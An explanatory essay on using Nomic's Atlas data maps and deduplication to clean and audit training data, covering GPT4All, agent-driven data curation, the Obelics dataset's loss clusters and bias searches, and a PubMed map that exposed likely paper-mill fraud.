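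MinHash can distinguish short statements that embeddings can't. If two ten-word sentences differ in one word near the middle, they share only one of their eleven different five-word pieces, a similarity of 0.09. But two 300-word recipes that differ only in the baking time share 291 of 301 pieces, a similarity of 0.97, so a threshold of 0.95 would merge them. Neither method reliably separates long texts that differ only in one important number.

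It makes sense to start with the methods that need less compute and use embeddings on what remains, as *CuraWeb* and *DecomposeRL* both do. *Data Deduplication Resources for Foundation Models*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, also advises checking whether duplicates do any harm. For instance, two hundred near-identical complaints about a recipe are good evidence that something is wrong with it.

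### Cleaning the training data for GPT4All

The best-documented use of Atlas to clean data is by Nomic itself, which built GPT4All, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, in March 2023. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues describe collecting about one million exchanges by sending prompts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo between 20 and 26 March. The prompts came from Stack Overflow, from a collection of assistant-style instructions called chip2, and from P3, a collection of prompts for standard language tasks.

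The team loaded the exchanges into Atlas and removed those in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had failed to respond or had given malformed output, which left 806,199. On the map, many of the P3 exchanges formed large, dense clusters of almost identical prompts and answers, so they dropped all of P3. That removed another 368,594 exchanges and left 437,605 for training.

Dropping all of P3 was blunt, since the team could have kept a sample of its answers or removed only the dense balls. Many of the answers were a single word, which may be right for some questions, but P3 didn't suit the team's purpose because they wanted a chatbot that gives varied and fuller answers.

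A later history of the project by Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023), also titled *GPT4All*, describes the first cut slightly differently. It lists the removed material as exchanges in which GPT-3.5-Turbo refused to respond, along with malformed and very short answers. Malformed output is an error, but a refusal may be intentional. Removing refusals is a choice about how the chatbot should behave, because a model trained without them has fewer examples of when to decline.

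In *GPT4All-J*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues cleaned the data for the next version by removing exact duplicates that they had noticed as uniform clusters on the map, and prompts of fewer than ten characters, such as "The" and "And". A short script could have found both, but the map showed them what to look for. A third version, Snoozy, used 739,259 exchanges after curation and deduplication with Atlas.

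No published experiment isolated the effect of this cleaning. The first GPT4All predicted the reference answers in a standard test set better than a rival model, alpaca-lora, but the two models' training data differed even before the cleaning. Snoozy did better than earlier versions on seven reasoning tests, but it had a larger base model and additional data. A fair test would have been to train one copy of the same model on the cleaned exchanges and another on an equally large random sample of the original million. Training the first model took about eight hours and cost about $100, so this test would have been cheap.

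### Agents that select and clean data

In 2025 Nomic made part of this work easier with a Hugging Face import. The user previews a public dataset and chooses the column to embed, and Atlas emails them when the map is ready. Nomic says the process takes a few minutes for 50,000 film reviews.

On 9 April 2025, Nomic announced the other addition, Atlas Analyst, an agent that answers questions about a dataset in plain language. According to Nomic's *Analyst*, it shows a plan, runs searches and filters, and highlights the relevant points, which the user can then tag. It cannot interpret clusters or outliers in the map's layout, so it couldn't identify the island of warranties by its position, though it might find the warranties through their topic label. Nomic advises users to verify important findings.

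More recent research also hands the decisions to agents. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) proposes an agent that plans the deduplication, filtering and augmentation of a dataset and shows the plan to a person before running it. In *LLM-AutoDP* (2026), agents choose a sequence of cleaning steps without seeing the data and revise it based on the results.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well general coding agents do the whole job of data curation. Each agent chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model and reported its average score on eight benchmarks, and the agent then revised its choice. Each session had ten rounds.

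| How the examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8 |
| Random 10,000 | 31.9 |
| D4, a deduplication method | 32.0 |
| LESS, a published selection method | 33.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, required to adapt published methods | 34.0 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The agent's lead over LESS is too small to mean much, especially as its score is the best of ten attempts on the same benchmarks. Without further instruction, it mostly adjusted the proportions of the different sources. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method in every round, it tried new kinds of selection much more often, and its best session reached 34.9. The winning method in that session chose examples with high model loss but excluded those with the highest loss, which were likely to be noise. Newer models may need less prompting to search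 widely.

Deduplication alone barely beat random selection here. The task was to pick the best 1.5% of the data, and removing repeats does little to identify the most useful examples, so this finding doesn't contradict the SemDeDup result. Kang and colleagues also warn that agents may discard underrepresented examples or tailor a dataset too closely to its benchmarks, and they recommend that a person or a program review the resulting dataset before anyone uses it. A data map colored by what the agent kept and discarded would be a good place to start that review.

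## What public maps have shown about errors and bias

### The case for looking at training data

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page report that disclosed nothing about how the company had built its training set. It cited competition and safety, and said it would share more technical details with some outside parties who could advise on what to publish. Schmidt objected in a widely shared Twitter thread (*Calling it shut on OpenAI*, 2023). He argued that training data exists to shape what a model produces, so people need to know what biases the data contains before they can decide where not to use the model. He also suspected, though he offered no direct evidence, that avoiding lawsuits was another reason, since secrecy makes it harder for people whose work is in the data to sue, as others had sued the image-generation company Stability AI.

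Schmidt was already working at Nomic, and he used two Atlas maps to support his case. For GPT-2, OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. Others later recreated that collection as OpenWebText, and Schmidt very easily found awful material on Nomic's map of it. For GPT-3, OpenAI used the Reddit-based collection as a standard for filtering Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The second map covered about 8 million documents from an open reproduction of that filtered set. That reproduction is part of a training collection called the Pile. Schmidt showed objectionable text there too, and pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had removed such text from its own version.

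The maps show that upvotes are a poor filter. But Schmidt didn't estimate how much of either collection was objectionable, and we can't infer that from the material being "easy to find". His argument also supports inspecting datasets more than publishing them, since an auditor bound to secrecy could use a map of the real data just as well. The better reason for opening a dataset to everyone is that people notice different faults.

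### Coloring Obelics by model loss

In August 2023 Hugging Face released Idefics, a model that reads images and text, along with its code, weights and training data. *OBELICS* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the web-page portion of that data, which contains 141 million documents and 353 million images. The researchers started with 41.2 billion pages from Common Crawl and kept about one in 290.

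*Evaluating Multimodal Models*, a joint account that Nomic and Hugging Face published in November 2023, describes what they found on a map of 11 million of these documents. Hugging Face supplied Idefics's own embedding of each document and the model's loss on it. Idefics learned to predict the next token on a page. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p, so the loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 90% and about 4.6 at 1%. A document's loss is normally the average over its tokens.

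On the map colored by loss, the highest and lowest values were concentrated in particular regions. This is somewhat expected, because the positions and the losses came from the same network. The grouping is still useful because someone can read twenty documents from a region and get a good idea of what thousands of others there are like.

Text with very high loss and text with very low loss are both worth reading. High-loss text may be nonsense, or the model may have failed to learn something real. Low-loss text may be so repetitive that the model has memorized it and would gain nothing from seeing it again. Checking only high-loss text would miss this repetition.

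One cluster of high-loss pages contained text that was grammatical but made no sense. A typical page begins "Download to handle the halter. The racing is out pitted." In the Atlas whitepaper, Duderstadt and colleagues show what appears to be the same cluster, with the topic label "Downloadable book". Nomic suggested that the pages came from faulty text extraction, cheap content farms or bad machine translation, and recommended removing them all.

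The filters that Laurençon and colleagues used check, among other things, that a text has enough common words and punctuation and not too much repetition. They also score it with a simple language model that predicts each word from the few words before it. Nonsense made of ordinary words in a plausible order can pass all of these checks, as these pages did. Idefics uses much more of the page as context, so it is more likely to assign a low probability to the text when a sentence about horses turns into one about geography.

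Other regions of high loss contained good text, such as poetry. Nomic described these regions as systematic failures of the model, but high loss on poetry doesn't by itself show a failure, because good poetry is hard for anyone to predict. To show one, Nomic would have had to compare Idefics with another model on the same poems. The fishing topic formed two peninsulas on the map, and only the eastern one had high loss. Nomic didn't report what distinguished them.

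### The placeholder that may not have been an error

The best-known low-loss finding is a peninsula of documents containing the string "END_OF_DOCUMENT_TOKEN_TO_BE_REPLACED". Nomic concluded that these documents were meant to be processed further but were missed. The whitepaper likewise attributes the string to a preprocessing error and reports that it entered the model's training data.

Laurençon and colleagues, however, say in their appendix that they inserted the string on purpose. Many web pages consist of the openings of several articles, each followed by a "read more" link, and the subject usually changes at the link. They put the string at those points and, during training, replaced it with the special token that marks the end of a text. If they replaced it every time, Idefics was never trained on the string, and the map showed the dataset as Hugging Face had stored it.

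The low loss doesn't settle the matter, because a long string that occurs several times on a page is easy to predict after its first appearance, whether or not the model was trained on it. Pages made of article openings also tend to follow a template. The appendix is more convincing because it gives the exact rule for inserting the string, but Hugging Face is credited as a co-author of the article that calls it a mistake. Someone could resolve this by running the released training code on a few of the documents and checking the model's input.

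Even if Idefics was unaffected, the finding was useful to other users of Obelics. Anyone who downloads the dataset without knowing about the replacement step will train a model on the placeholder. Hugging Face's description of the dataset, where most users would look first, doesn't mention it.

Another low-loss topic was labeled "Jesus Christ", and Nomic warned that it might bias Idefics toward Christian language. Nomic may be right, but low loss only means that the model predicts such text well from the words before it. Thousands of sites quote the same Bible verses word for word, which would be enough to lower the loss. Testing whether Idefics brings up Christianity unprompted would require asking it neutral questions and counting how often it does so.

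### Comparing the map with a random sample

Laurençon and colleagues also checked Obelics by reading 250 randomly chosen documents. They found that 7% contained spam, advertising, text in other languages or something else that the filters had missed. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 4% and 11%, or about 6 to 15 million documents. Nomic found its clusters by browsing the map, and did not report how many documents they contain or how common such faults are elsewhere.

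On the other hand, the random sample contained no pornographic images, while the map has a cluster labeled "Sex". According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OBELICS*, this cluster consists mostly of descriptions of pornographic films, with images. The card also mentions clusters of advertisements for sex workers and reports of violent shootings. The sample and the map are compatible, because 250 documents could include no pornography even if 1% of the dataset, or 1.4 million documents, were pornographic. The map was better at finding a rare kind of document because it grouped those documents together.

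At least one large fault was invisible on the map. Hugging Face mistakenly left in documents from website owners who had opted out of AI training, and these made up more than 4% of the dataset. A recipe whose owner has opted out reads like any other recipe, so it appears among the other recipes on the map. A map could have shown the problem only if someone had already looked up each document's opt-out status and colored the dots by it.

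Nobody has published a count of the faults that people missed on this map. Nomic chose which regions to write about and was promoting its product, as it was when it described the GPT4All cleaning. Hugging Face is the closest to an independent source, but it built the dataset and worked with Nomic on the map. Nomic has also published articles jointly with Atlas users. One from June 2024, with the tourism network NECSTouR, has a title crediting Atlas with cutting development time and is more a customer testimonial than a test.

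### What a search for "race" can and cannot show

In the whitepaper, Duderstadt and colleagues searched the Obelics map for every document containing the word "race". The matches appeared in several separate places, including a political region and a group of pages about Formula 1. A plain count would have added these together, but with the map, someone studying how the dataset treats race could go straight to the documents in the political region. Duderstadt and colleagues hope that experts on such subjects, including those who can't program, will use maps in this way.

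The search shows where the word "race" is concentrated, but it does not measure bias. A dense patch of documents about race and politics could consist of racist essays, histories of the civil rights movement or ordinary election news, and all three would look the same when the map is zoomed out. An exact search also misses pages that discuss ethnicity without using the word.

A first step toward measurement is to test which words occur together more often than chance would predict. Hugging Face did this on about 50,000 Obelics documents with a score called normalized pointwise mutual information:

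nPMI = ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of documents containing one word, p(y) the share containing the other, and p(x, y) the share containing both. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, negative if they occur together less often, and 1 if neither occurs without the other.

Suppose that "she" occurs in 10,000 of 50,000 documents, "escort" in 100, and both in 40. By chance, both would be expected in 20, so the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.10. If "he" occurs in 15,000 documents and appears with "escort" in 15, when 30 would be expected by chance, the score is about −0.09. The difference of 0.18 between the unrounded scores means that "escort" is more associated with "she" than with "he". In the real data, Hugging Face found that "escort" was more associated with "she" and "her", and "colour" with "him" and "his".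 Words about work, such as "jobs" and "government", were also more associated with "she" and "her", contrary to the usual stereotype.

Inspecting the map tests only the data. To find out whether Idefics treats people unfairly, researchers would have to give it many pairs of images and questions that differ only in the apparent race or gender of the person shown, and compare the answers. If the answers differed, researchers still wouldn't know whether the documents in the map's political region caused the difference. To find out, they would need to train a second model with those documents removed or rebalanced and repeat the test. The map helps at the start of this process, when researchers are deciding which documents to suspect.

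### Maps of tweets and generated images

Nomic also made public maps of collections for people who wanted to explore them. These covered 5.4 million tweets, 6.4 million images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 16,623 abstracts from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Duderstadt's 2025 lecture slides, *Explainable & Accessible AI*, divide a Twitter map into regions for politics, personal conversation, commerce and media. This is a reasonable picture of the collection, but readers can't infer much from it about Twitter as a whole because the slides don't explain how the tweets were chosen.

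On a map of Stable Diffusion images, Duderstadt pointed out a "Muppet Axis", presumably a direction in which the images look increasingly like Muppets. The example shows that browsing a map can be useful, though it is unclear what anyone should do about this pattern.

Another slide, headed "Encoder Dependence", is more useful for judging errors. It links to a map that combines Nomic's and OpenAI's embeddings of Wikipedia articles. If a strange grouping appears with one embedding model and disappears with another, the first model probably produced it. Checking a second model would have been a quick way to raise that suspicion about the frogs that Duderstadt and colleagues found beside Homer.

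### The PubMed map

The map of 21 million biomedical abstracts is much better tested than any of these, but González-Márquez and colleagues did not make it with Atlas. They produced the embeddings with PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, and laid them out with OpenTSNE. Nomic's contribution was one of the five authors, Schmidt, and the public website, which uses Deepscatter and runs on Nomic's servers. The findings are therefore evidence for data maps in general, but they don't test Atlas's own embeddings, layout, topic labels or duplicate detection.

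González-Márquez and colleagues first used the map to clean their data. About 27,000 abstracts broke off mid-sentence, and these formed their own clusters because of how they ended, regardless of topic. The team removed them, then used the map to form hypotheses, which they checked against the original embeddings or against facts such as a paper's date and authors.

The most noticeable feature was an island of papers about COVID-19. It contained 59% of the COVID papers, although the pandemic affected nearly every branch of medicine. The team used the embeddings to confirm that the COVID literature was unusually isolated. There, 81% of the nearest neighbors of COVID papers were also about COVID, compared with 64% for HIV and 58% for influenza.

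Two other studies followed changes over time. Neuroscience papers split into a cellular half and a behavioral half, and the behavioral papers were newer on average. The embeddings showed the same shift, from physiology and pharmacology toward psychology, psychiatry and computation. Machine learning reached radiology soon after 2015 and then psychiatry and neurology, while dermatology and gynecology had almost none until about 2020. That count covers only papers that use the phrase "machine learning" in their abstracts.

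For the study of gender, the team inferred authors' genders from their first names and found that women were 42% of first authors and 29% of last authors, who are usually the senior researchers. Coloring the map by gender revealed differences within fields that their averages conceal. In surgery, 24% of first authors were women, but the share was 61% in a cluster on veterinary surgery. In healthcare, the share was 34% in a cluster on financial management and 68% in one on patient care.

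These imbalances are real, but they don't show whether journals or employers treated anyone unfairly. Showing that would require data on who applied, who submitted papers and who was turned down. The name records came from the United States and yielded no result for more than a third of the available first names, so the figures describe Western researchers better than others.

The last study looked at fraud. The 11,756 papers on the map that PubMed had marked as retracted were concentrated in a few areas, especially research on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA. Paper mills, which sell fake research papers, are known to work in these fields. In one small region, 45 of 422 papers had been retracted, nearly 190 times the rate for the whole map.

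González-Márquez and colleagues then read 25 unretracted papers from that region. The titles followed the same formula, the structure and figures were similar, and 24 of the 25 papers had authors at Chinese hospitals. The team regards these as common signs of paper-mill work. But they had no comparison group, and honest papers on such a narrow subject might look alike too. A reader who didn't know which region each paper came from could have compared these 25 with 25 from a similar region with few retractions.

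Better evidence came after the analysis, when the Retraction Watch database became public. It listed 3,572 more retracted papers on the map that PubMed had not marked, and most of them lay in areas the team had already called suspicious. This comes close to a successful prediction, but it isn't quite independent, because fraud investigators already knew which subjects paper mills prefer and probably looked there first. The team concludes only that editors should examine the remaining papers in those areas, not that the papers are fake.
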